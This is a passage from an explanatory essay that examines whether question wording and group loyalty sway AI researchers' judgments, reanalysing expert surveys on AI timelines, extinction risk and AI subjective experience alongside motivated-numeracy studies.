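- Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), publishing their plan of analysis in advance. Some researchers call the result mixed and others call it a failure to replicate.
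- Maguire and colleagues, in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested 1,114 Americans on tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did equally well on every table, so there was no partisan gap for numeracy to widen.

The COVID-19 result is surprising because these topics bitterly divided Americans. It suggests that people's politics don't always affect how they read a table about a partisan topic.

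The strongest test is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Kahan and Peters had argued that replications needed a large sample of typical Americans, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a panel recruited at random from the whole US population and checked with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. Each of the 2,355 participants saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same four numbers as before.

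People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, and numeracy helped about equally whether the answer was unwelcome or welcome (estimated benefits of 0.110 and 0.111, p = 0.94 for the difference). Numeracy therefore neither widened nor closed the gap between partisans.

For gun control, the original subject, the pattern leaned the other way. A welcome answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people in the lower half for numeracy and by 2 points in the upper half, where the difference could easily be chance. Only the tables about taxes gave a result like the original one, and it was not statistically significant. These single-topic comparisons are much weaker evidence than the overall result, because each topic had only about 470 people, fewer than the 550 or so who saw a gun table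 in the original experiment.

The experiments make it fairly likely that people read evidence more carefully when it seems at first to conflict with their politics. The claim that skill makes this worse rests mainly on the original experiment and the Australian one, and results from the most representative sample contradict it. Skill could still slightly amplify the bias on particular topics.

### Could different expectations produce the same pattern?

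Even if the original result were solid, it might not show that people were defending their group. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, point out that political identity usually goes together with prior beliefs about the facts. A Democrat and a Republican may want different things to be true about gun laws, but they also expect different things to be true. Most experiments can't show whether the wish or the expectation matters.

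Suppose that everyone wants the right answer and nobody cares what their friends think. People take the shortcut first and then decide whether to check it. They check 80% of the time if the shortcut's answer surprises them, and 20% of the time if it is what they expected. A numerate person who checks finds the correct answer 90% of the time, and a less numerate person 30% of the time. Since the shortcut is always wrong, only people who check can be right. These invented numbers give the following accuracy:

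| | Shortcut surprises them | Shortcut is what they expected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More numerate people | 72% | 18% | 54 points |
| Less numerate people | 24% | 6% | 18 points |

Skill widens the gap from 18 points to 54 even when loyalty plays no part. If Democrats expect gun bans to reduce crime and Republicans expect them not to, the results will look exactly like motivated numeracy.

Checking surprising results more carefully is often good practice. An engineer who measures an efficiency above 100% should look for a fault in the instruments before announcing a discovery. This habit leaves more errors in expected results and makes disagreements last longer, but it isn't dishonest. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* also examines the mechanism that Kahan and colleagues propose for their effect. In that mechanism, motivation matters only when a person decides whether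 to keep thinking, and surprise could affect that decision in the same way.

Some results suggest that expectations matter. In the original experiment, a person with average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to be right when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggested that many people of all political views expected a ban not to work, and so would have been suspicious when the shortcut implied that it did. In the COVID-19 experiment too, some scenarios were much easier in one version than in the other for both Democrats and Republicans, so party loyalty can't explain the difference.

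Two experiments measured people's expectations directly and got conflicting results. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, asked 1,000 American online workers beforehand how likely gun control was to raise or lower crime. Numeracy widened the gap between people with different expectations but not between people with different political identities, as the expectations account predicts. However, Yu and Opfer published their plan only after collecting and analysing data from 429 participants, which left them freer to choose between the two measures.

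Stagnaro and colleagues found that answers matching people's prior beliefs were 6 points more likely to be correct, and numeracy didn't change this. Accounting for prior beliefs only reduced the effect of political identity from 9 points to 8, which suggests that party loyalty has some influence of its own. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a short question about a topic measures a person's beliefs imperfectly. Any beliefs it misses may be correlated with party, and the analysis would then count their effect as loyalty.

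Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that standard designs often cannot show that motivation caused the result, because experimenters can randomly assign the table people see but not their politics. A better test would vary the motive, for example by paying a random half of the participants for correct answers. Payment should shrink the partisan gap more if people misread the table because they wanted a particular answer than if they misread it because they expected that answer.

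Yu and Opfer also found an easier way to improve accuracy. They drew each row of the table as a line of the same length, with green for cases where crime fell and red for cases where it rose, so readers could compare the shares without dividing. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, and the benefit was similar whether or not the data supported people's politics. Much of the difficulty is therefore arithmetic, even on a divisive subject.

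### Judges, lawyers and law students

Professional training might protect people where general skill does not. In 2016 Kahan and other colleagues published an experiment on 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants decided how a statute applied to a dispute. The details of the dispute could make one outcome more appealing to people with particular cultural values.

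The public's answers followed their values, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. The law students were only slightly less biased than the public. On subjects such as climate change and marijuana legalisation, the judges were as divided by their values as everyone else. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect people from this bias, but only when they reason about law.

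This is the clearest case so far of experts resisting an influence that moved lay people on the same problem. It is narrow, though, because lawyers share a method for interpreting statutes, practise it daily, and criticise each other's mistakes. The students' results suggest that a few years of instruction are not enough, but the people who become judges may have been more even-handed to begin with. An experiment with 253 judges could also have missed a small effect of values, and deciding how to read a statute in a questionnaire is calmer than deciding a real case that is in the news.

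This resistance may not extend to other biases, since the judges that Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested showed anchoring and hindsight bias even on legal questions.

When AI researchers put a probability on human extinction, their task is more like a judge forming an opinion about climate change than a judge reading a statute, because no professional method leads to an answer. Deciding whether an experiment shows that a model deceives its users is closer to reading a statute, because the field has shared standards for experiments and people who check them.

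### What would group loyalty mean for AI researchers?

Applying these findings to AI researchers is conjecture, because none of the experiments above included them as a group or measured what they are loyal to. In the United States, political party is an obvious candidate for lay people, but it may matter less within a technical field whose members mostly work in universities and companies, often in different countries. At least three other loyalties could take its place:

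| Possible loyalty | What it might do | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Career | People who make models more capable doubt evidence of danger, while people paid to work on safety accept it too easily | People may choose their work because of what they already believe |
| Employer | Company staff are more sceptical than academics of evidence that would slow their products | Heads of several AI companies have themselves warned of extinction |
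| Camp in the debate | People who stress extinction, people who stress present harms and people who dismiss both each favour their own side's evidence | Many researchers may not belong to any camp |

A researcher's camp in the AI risk debate is the closest match to Kahan's theory. Cultural cognition is about keeping the respect of people who share one's values, while a career or an employer gives someone a financial interest in an answer. A member of a safety team who came to think extinction very unlikely might lose friends as well as a job. A researcher known for criticising talk of extinction would also have a lot to lose by changing sides. A specialist in medical imaging who has never taken part in the argument has much less to lose, and might read the same evidence as calmly as most people read about skin cream.

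If camps do work like this, readers might infer from a term like "existential risk" which side a message comes from before they reach its argument. An experimenter could test this by giving half of a group of researchers an argument that uses the term and the other half the same argument in neutral language. As with Andrews's farmers, opposite reactions could cancel out in the average, so the experimenter would have to ask about camp beforehand and analyse each one separately.

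Differences in expectations would be hard to rule out here too. Someone who joined a safety team because they already thought AI was dangerous will find evidence of danger unsurprising. If they examine a reassuring study more closely than an alarming one, the reason could be loyalty or a sincere prior belief. An experimenter would need to measure what researchers expect a study to find, as well as where they work and whom they agree with.

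The four-number table would probably be too easy. Machine learning researchers compare rates like these all the time, and if nearly all of them answer correctly, the test can't show whether loyalty affects their answers. A harder test would describe an experiment on a safety technique, with a subtle flaw in its design, and ask whether the conclusion follows. Half of the researchers would read that the technique had worked and half that it had failed, with the same flaw in both versions. Another group would read about an equally flawed experiment on an uncontroversial topic such as image compression. If researchers find the flaw more often when they dislike the result, and only for the safety technique, that would be the first sign that loyalty affects their professional judgment as well as their opinions.

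## How far does wording move AI researchers' own risk estimates?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI provides the best direct evidence, because its organisers randomly assigned AI researchers different versions of the same questions. Wording had a large effect on researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people, but a small effect on their estimates of extinction risk. The survey had no lay group, so it can't show whether wording affects researchers less than it affects other people.

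AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in October 2023. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 people took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The forecasts are now out of date; for example, respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, and it has already done so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still relies on the survey's dates, though it lists framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

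### Asking for a year or a probability

Each researcher answered all the timing questions in one of two formats, chosen at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

One event was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The longest period for this event was 40 years instead of 50 because the organisers kept a mistake from the first survey for consistency.

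Both formats ask for points on the same curve. A researcher who thinks that there is a 50% chance within 20 years should say "20 years" in one format and "50%" in the other. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the public data and gives the median answers:

| Fixed probabilities | Median answer | Fixed years | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
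| Years until a 10% chance | 5 years | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 years | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 years | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

Researchers asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while those asked for a probability gave 30% at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% at 17 years for the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities format and at 34 years for the 837 in the fixed-years format. Adamczewski shows that this type of curve fits some people's answers badly, but that can't explain the gap, because the raw medians also differ by a factor of two.

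The same thing happened with other events. On machines replacing retail salespeople, about 85% of researchers in the fixed-probabilities format gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. In the fixed-years format, the median chance given for 2043 was just 50%.

A gap of 17 years is large compared with real changes of opinion. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, conducted before and after the release of ChatGPT, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Anyone who compared a fixed-years survey from one year with a fixed-probabilities survey from the next could mistake an effect of the question format for a change in researchers' opinions.

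The survey doesn't show why the format matters. Respondents may take a list of years as a hint about what the organisers consider plausible, or they may hesitate to give a high probability to a date that someone else chose. Either way, most researchers probably don't have a settled probability curve in mind that they can use to answer in any format. Adamczewski suggests that purists might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

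### Tasks or occupations

Two descriptions of full automation produced an even larger gap. A random group of 774 researchers forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 forecast for machines doing every task.

An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If the two descriptions mean the same thing, the whole gap is a framing effect. But the questions also differed in other ways:

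- Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".
- Before the question about all occupations, researchers forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their forecasts later.
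- Some may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work.
- Some may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when the machines would be feasible.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) discuss all of these in a preprint of the paper and say they don't know what causes the gap.

The missing instruction about disruption is unlikely to be the whole cause. Suppose that a major disruption would prevent automation for good, and that the two questions are otherwise equivalent. Then

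chance for occupations by a given year = chance for tasks by that year × chance of no disruption

In Adamczewski's reproduction of the original curves, the chance by 2110 is about 80% for tasks and 50% for occupations. For a disruption alone to explain this gap, researchers would have to expect one with a probability of nearly 40%. By 2051 the figures are just over 50% for tasks and 20% for occupations, which would require a probability of about 60%. But a disruption can't be more likely to have happened by 2051 than by 2110, so something else must contribute to the gap.

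The gap appears within each answer format, so the format isn't the cause either. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. An experimenter could separate the remaining explanations by giving both questions the same instruction and leaving out the four example occupations for a random half of respondents.

This gap affects what other people learn from the survey. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint and found that seven reported a date for full automation. Six gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks, and one gave both.

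### Three questions about extinction

Dates are not risks, and a researcher who is unsure when machines will surpass people could still have a steady view of how dangerous they will be. To test this, the organisers gave each researcher one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on", then named a cause, and continued "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version then added a time limit. The preprint gives the results:

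| Version | Cause | Time limit | People | Mean | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| 100 years | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The median for the loss-of-control question is twice the median for the general one, which makes the effect look bigger than it is. Most people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The share who answered 10% or more rose by only 4 points, but this took it past half, so the median rose from 5% to 10%. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and a rough calculation gives a plausible range of 1 to 5.5 points for the true difference. The 3.2-point difference is about 0.13 standard deviations, around a fifth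 of the effect Kühberger estimated for the disease problem.

### Why the narrower event can't be more likely

The direction of this small effect is odd. Every extinction caused by losing control of AI is also an extinction caused by AI advances, but the reverse isn't true. A terrorist might use an obedient AI system to design a lethal virus, for instance. The two probabilities are therefore related like this:

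chance from AI advances = chance from loss of control + chance from AI advances in other ways

The last term can't be negative, so the total is at least the chance from loss of control alone. Someone who gives 8% to loss of control and 3% to everything else has to give 11% to the general question.

Each researcher saw only one of the three questions, so no individual broke this rule. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if every researcher would have given at least as high a number for the general question as for loss of control, the general group's mean should have been at least as high too, apart from chance. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey used the same two questions and found a similar gap, with means of 15.7% for the general question and 20.5% for loss of control, though only about 150 people answered each.

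So at least some researchers would have given the narrower event a higher probability. A comparison between different people can't show how many. The 3-point gap could arise if everyone raised their answer by 3 points, or if one researcher in 16 raised theirs by 50.

One likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the event easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman reported a similar result in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group gave a higher chance to both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

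The other explanation is that some researchers misread the question. They may have estimated how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI, instead of the chance that humans lose control and then go extinct. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control and a 40% chance that this would then lead to extinction. The correct answer is 12%, but a researcher who misread the question would write 40%, even if their view of the risk was consistent.

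The 100-year question also covers a narrower event than the general one, so its answers should be lower, and they were. The drop in the mean could be chance, but the 6-percentage-point drop in the share who answered 10% or more probably isn't. Researchers did take account of the wording when it obviously excluded some outcomes.

Grace and colleagues don't discuss another inconsistency in the survey. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, lower than the mean for any of the three extinction questions, although an extremely bad outcome should include extinction and similar disasters. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as close, which is true of the medians but not of the means.

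Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have made people weigh extinction against the alternatives. Some may also have counted permanent disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". This wasn't a randomised experiment, because the organisers didn't assign the question at random. But the people who answered it also answered one of the extinction questions, so the public data could show how many contradicted themselves.

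### Would researchers give tiny numbers if asked differently?

All three extinction questions asked for a percentage, and none showed the odds of other rare events. Lay people have given far lower estimates of extinction risk after seeing such odds. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' knowledge of AI and "quantitative training may reduce their susceptibility", but their survey didn't test this. Accountants also have quantitative training, and in the 2025 experiment by Reyna, Roue and colleagues, wording affected them about as much as it affected students.

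Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends the percentages in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025). She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good reply to the worry that people round up, but a weaker one to the possibility that seeing the odds of rare events would change their estimates.

Grace also argues that if thinking more about rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI's social impacts should give lower numbers, and they don't. But thinking about AI isn't the same as practice with very small odds, and people who were already worried about AI may have thought about it more.

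### An example that changed nothing

One change of wording had no visible effect on answers to a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. Everyone saw four examples of such research, including work on making AI systems easier to interpret and on long-term existential risks. A random half also saw a fifth, finding and reducing biases in AI models.

Among 1,329 researchers, responses to the two versions differed by 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.56). By a rough calculation, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.15. Across both versions, 70% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

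This is the closest the survey comes to an emphasis frame, since bias is a present harm and the other examples include extinction. It is a mild one, though, because a fifth item in a list that already mentions existential risk is far less persuasive than an essay about either subject. The result shows that researchers don't react to every change of wording, but it doesn't show whether they would resist a one-sided argument.

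### Seniority and prior thought

Seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought a disaster was. Overall, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations, 55% of those who had started a PhD by 2003, and 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their current field. Without the size of that last group, it's hard to know whether its lower figure is more than chance.

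Researchers who had thought more about AI's social impacts gave higher estimates. Their median answer to the extinction questions was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about these impacts a little or very little. Grace and colleagues point out that concern may lead people to think about the subject, and that thinking about it may also lead to concern.

One comparison in their appendix makes prior thought seem to matter much more. In it, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table gives a median of 5% for both groups. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, their median must also be above 10%, so at least one of the tables is wrong. The larger gap also fits badly with the 38% of all respondents who gave 10% or more. The medians of 9% and 5% for the extinction questions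 are a safer guide.

None of these figures show how much wording affected each group. An invented example, using two of the extinction questions, shows the difference:

| Group | General question | Loss-of-control question | Average of the two | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | 5% | 15% | 10% | 10 points |
| Senior researchers | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Wording has a large effect on one group and none on the other, but the two groups have the same average, so an analyst who combined the questions would report that seniority makes no difference. Groups can also have different averages but the same wording effect. If people who had thought a lot answered 7% and 11%, and people who had thought little answered 3% and 7%, wording would shift both groups by 4 points.

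Grace and colleagues break down the answers by wording and by type of researcher, but don't report the effect of wording within each type. Adamczewski's reanalysis covers how to combine the forecasts, not who gave them.

The anonymised data are public, so an analyst could test whether framing effects shrink with expertise if the data include the questions about careers and prior thought. The answer format would be the best place to start because its effect is so large. The extinction questions differ by about 3 points, so even if that effect were completely absent in one group, the absence would be hard to detect. Prior thought would be easier to study than seniority, because the published table on thought covers 1,734 people, while the appendix's comparisons of timelines by citations and by years in the field each cover only a little over 200.

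### Do the questions presuppose the risk?

Some researchers object to every version of the extinction questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part in the survey. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. Some of the questions tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

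The objection to the assumption applies to the question about long-run impact, but not to the three extinction questions, which don't mention high-level machine intelligence. Answers to the long-run question were lower on average, so there is no sign that the assumption inflated the headline figures. But the questions differ in too many ways to rule out that it did.

The objection that merely mentioning extinction makes it seem plausible is harder to answer. Every version mentions extinction, so comparing them can't measure this effect. Someone who had never considered the possibility might reasonably infer that a survey wouldn't include a question about something that couldn't happen, and write 5% instead of 0%. The "extremely bad" option, which gives extinction as its example, could have the same effect.

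The survey does allow a partial test. About half the respondents answered questions about more familiar risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. If mentioning a danger makes it seem more likely, mentioning other dangers first might change the extinction estimates. A fuller test would be to ask a random group to list the most important effects they expect from AI, with probabilities, and count how many mention extinction unprompted.

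Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complains that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction. The loss-of-control question does name a mechanism, though a vague one, and respondents gave higher estimates on it than on the general question. More detail would make the questions clearer but might not lower the estimates.

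Grace replies that it is important to know whether AI researchers see extinction as a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. According to the FAQ, the organisers tested questions by having people explain aloud what they thought each one meant, and the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median estimate of 5%.

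These precautions are good evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the sample. But Dietterich objects to the questions themselves, and people who have hardly thought about a subject may be the most easily influenced by wording. The FAQ also concedes that the phrase about extinction or disempowerment makes it impossible to know how many respondents meant literal extinction. Asking a random half of respondents about extinction alone would settle that.

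Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggests that junior people were more likely to respond to the survey. Consistent with this, the organisers found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Seniority made little difference to the estimates, so their lower response rate probably didn't distort the averages much, but it leaves less data on how wording affects senior researchers.

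### Earlier and later surveys

The 2023 survey was the third in a series, after similar ones in 2016 and 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions in 2022 were identical to those in 2016. This makes it possible to check whether the effects of wording lasted:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
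| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the two | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wanted safety research to have a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The gap between tasks and occupations appeared every time, as did the later forecasts in the fixed-years format, so these effects are not accidents of one sample. They also persisted through a period when many more researchers must have started thinking about the future of AI.

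Between 2022 and 2023, the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Because so many people chose the same round number, the median can stay the same even when estimates change. The same clustering made the median exaggerate the difference between two of the extinction questions.

Surveys with different wording are much harder to compare. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from two of the same conferences, but reworded many questions. The median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in the surveys before and after. The new wording may have lowered the estimate, but so may the different year or respondents.

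The same problem affects a newer result. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked which rate of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one. Researchers may have become more cautious in those three years, but more people might also agree to slow AI down than would say that slower progress makes them optimistic. Asking a random half of the new sample the old question would have separated these two explanations.

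## Do AI researchers' judgments move less than lay people's?

The closest available comparison gives no sign that AI researchers' judgments move less than lay people's. In May 2024, a survey asked AI researchers and the US public the same questions about AI, in more than one version. Changing the question format moved the two groups' forecasts about equally far, and changing one detail of a scenario moved the researchers slightly further. Neither question was about danger to people, though, so the survey doesn't directly test framing effects on risk judgments. The studies that ask about extinction lack either a lay group or random assignment.

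### One forecast in two formats

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including seeing things and feeling pleasure or pain. The AI researchers had published in 2022 at the same six conferences and journals sampled by the 2023 survey of AI authors. The lay people came from an online panel that matched the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and politics.

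About half of each group, presumably chosen at random, answered in the fixed-years format. They gave the chance that such a system existed already, the chance for 2034 and the chance for 2100. The other half answered in the fixed-probabilities format, naming the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. These are the median answers:

| Question | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
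| Chance in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Medians can be compared across the formats because if half of a group names 2100 or an earlier year for a 90% chance, that half must think the chance by 2100 is at least 90%. The researchers' median for 2100 was 70% in the fixed-years format and, in effect, 90% when they named the year themselves, a shift of 20 percentage points. The public's median for 2100 was 60% in the fixed-years format. In the other format it had already reached 90% by 2075, so the shift was at least 30 points. Taken at face value, the format moved the public at least 10 points further than it moved the researchers.

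That comparison is not a formal test. The four medians come from four different groups of people, and without a margin of error we can't tell how much of a gap between them is chance. Individual answers varied widely. The middle half of the researchers' answers for 2100 ran from 30% to 95%, and the middle half of the public's from 24% to 95%. Medians can also jump from one round number to another when people give round answers. The researchers' median was 70% and the public's was 60%, but the means were 61% and 58%, and chance could easily produce a gap that small (p = 0.21).

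### Why the test between formats found nothing

Dreksler and colleagues did run a test between the two formats and found no significant difference (p = 0.88). It would be easy to read this as showing that the format had no effect on anyone. To put all the answers on one scale, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then compared the year in which each curve reached 50%. The means of those curves show why this particular comparison came out flat:

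| Chance by | Researchers, fixed years | Researchers, fixed probabilities | Public, fixed years | Public, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% | 22% | 5% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% | 39% | 30% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% | 51% | 54% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% | 64% | 78% |

People who answered for fixed years gave higher chances for the near future and lower ones for the distant future. The curves cross in the 2040s, close to where they reach 50%, so the test compared the formats only where their answers agree. It also pooled researchers with the public, so it could not have detected a format effect that was present in only one group.

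The table allows a rough version of the missing comparison. For 2100, the format moved the researchers' mean by 11 points and the public's by 14. For 2025, it moved them by 14 and 17 points in the other direction, and for 2034 by 10 and 9. In log-odds, the researchers' shift for 2100 is still smaller, at 0.54 against 0.68. If the fitted chances vary between people about as much as the raw answers do, the researchers' true shift for 2100 could be anywhere from 5 points larger than the public's to 11 points smaller. Since the public's shift was only 14 points, researchers could be almost immune to the format or somewhat more sensitive to it than the public. The published tests compare the groups with each other and the formats with each other, but they don't test whether the format moved one group more. A proper test would need the individual responses.

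The agreement around 2050 is surprising, because among the published authors surveyed in 2023 the fixed-years format put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years later than the other format did. The lists of years may explain the difference between the surveys, since the 2023 list ended 40 years out and this one ended 76 years out. If people spread their answers over whatever years they see, a longer list would change the shape of their curves. That would also be a framing effect, and nothing here suggests that researchers are unaffected by it.

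### The missing "never"

In the fixed-probabilities format, everyone had to type a year and could not answer "never", a flaw that probably affected the public more than AI researchers. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

All respondents also gave the chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. The median was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. At least half of the public therefore thought the probability of AI subjective experience could never rise above 75%. They had no truthful answer when the survey asked for the year when it would reach 90%. At least half of the researchers gave "never" 10% or less and could answer truthfully.

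So if the format did move the public further at the distant end, the survey form may be the reason. People who had no way to record their doubts had to write down a year anyway, which would make their two sets of answers disagree even if their opinion was settled. Some may have tried to express "never" by typing a huge number, but the analysis dropped any year from 9999 onwards.

The fitted curves have the same problem, because they all eventually rise to 100%. No curve fitted the answers of 109 people, and leaving them out is probably why the public's median for 2100 in the fixed-years format is 60% in the raw answers and 70% in the fitted ones.

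The flaw would be much worse for questions about extinction. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI ever causes extinction could not name a year by which the chance reaches 10%. But surveys about extinction nearly always ask for a probability, so a difference between researchers and the public on questions that ask for a year would not carry over to those surveys.

### A company with and without safeguards

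The same survey contains a better experiment. Dreksler and colleagues asked both groups to imagine working at a technology company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model may have subjective experience. A random third read only this. Another third also read that the company had no safeguards to make painful experiences in the AI less likely, and the last third read that it did. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

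| Version | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not mentioned | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| No safeguards | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| Safeguards in place | 0.54 | 0.25 |

Reading that there were no safeguards lowered the researchers' support by 1.12 points and the public's by 0.74, compared with reading a version that didn't mention safeguards. This is the opposite of what we would expect if expertise made people less susceptible to framing.

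The published analysis doesn't test whether researchers really moved more than the public (1.12 points versus 0.74), because its statistical model assumed that each version shifted both groups by the same amount. (The model estimated four quantities from 1,182 answers, and letting the shifts differ would have required two more.) A rough calculation from the means and standard deviations puts the difference at 0.38 points, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.73. That would be significant on its own, but it is the largest of the three differences between the groups, and a test of all three versions together gives a p-value of about 0.10. The evidence supports little beyond the conclusion that researchers moved at least about as much as the public.

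Researchers may have moved further because they took it for granted that a company would have some safeguards. They gave almost the same rating whether the scenario mentioned safeguards or left them out, so "no safeguards" would have come as a surprise. The public rated the project less favorably when the scenario didn't mention safeguards than when it did, though that gap could be chance. If lay people already half expected there to be none, reading "no safeguards" would have changed their judgment less. Experts' habit of filling in what a message leaves out is supposed to make framing effects smaller. Here it could have made one larger, because the researchers assumed there were safeguards and the "no safeguards" version contradicted that.

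The public also started closer to the bottom of the scale, so it had less room to fall. "No safeguards" is a fact about the company, and anyone who cares about the matter ought to respond to it. The experiment therefore shows how both groups react to a relevant detail about an AI project, which makes it closer to an emphasis frame than to the disease problem. The harm in question is also to the AI system, not to people.

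### Experience and suffering

Emphasising pain seems to make both groups more doubtful, the public more than researchers. Early in the survey, everyone picked the earliest year in which an AI system would more likely than not have each of eight mental capacities. For "subjective experience", 12% of researchers and 24% of the public chose "never". For the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, 21% and 47% did. The change of wording added 10 points among researchers and 23 among the public, and the public's shift is also larger in log-odds.

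Everyone saw all eight items side by side and could compare them, so this wasn't an experiment. The two capacities also differ, and a lay person may consistently believe that a machine could have a point of view but could never suffer.

Researchers also gave lower estimates when the question emphasized pain. In a later part of the survey, which only the researchers saw, their median estimate of the chance that AI systems able to feel pain and suffering will exist by 2100 was 40%. The fixed-years group's median for subjective experience had been 70%, although their definition also mentioned pain. Some drop is right, since every AI system that suffers has subjective experience, but not necessarily the other way round. We can't tell from two medians whether 30 points is too much.

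### How far a format can move lay people

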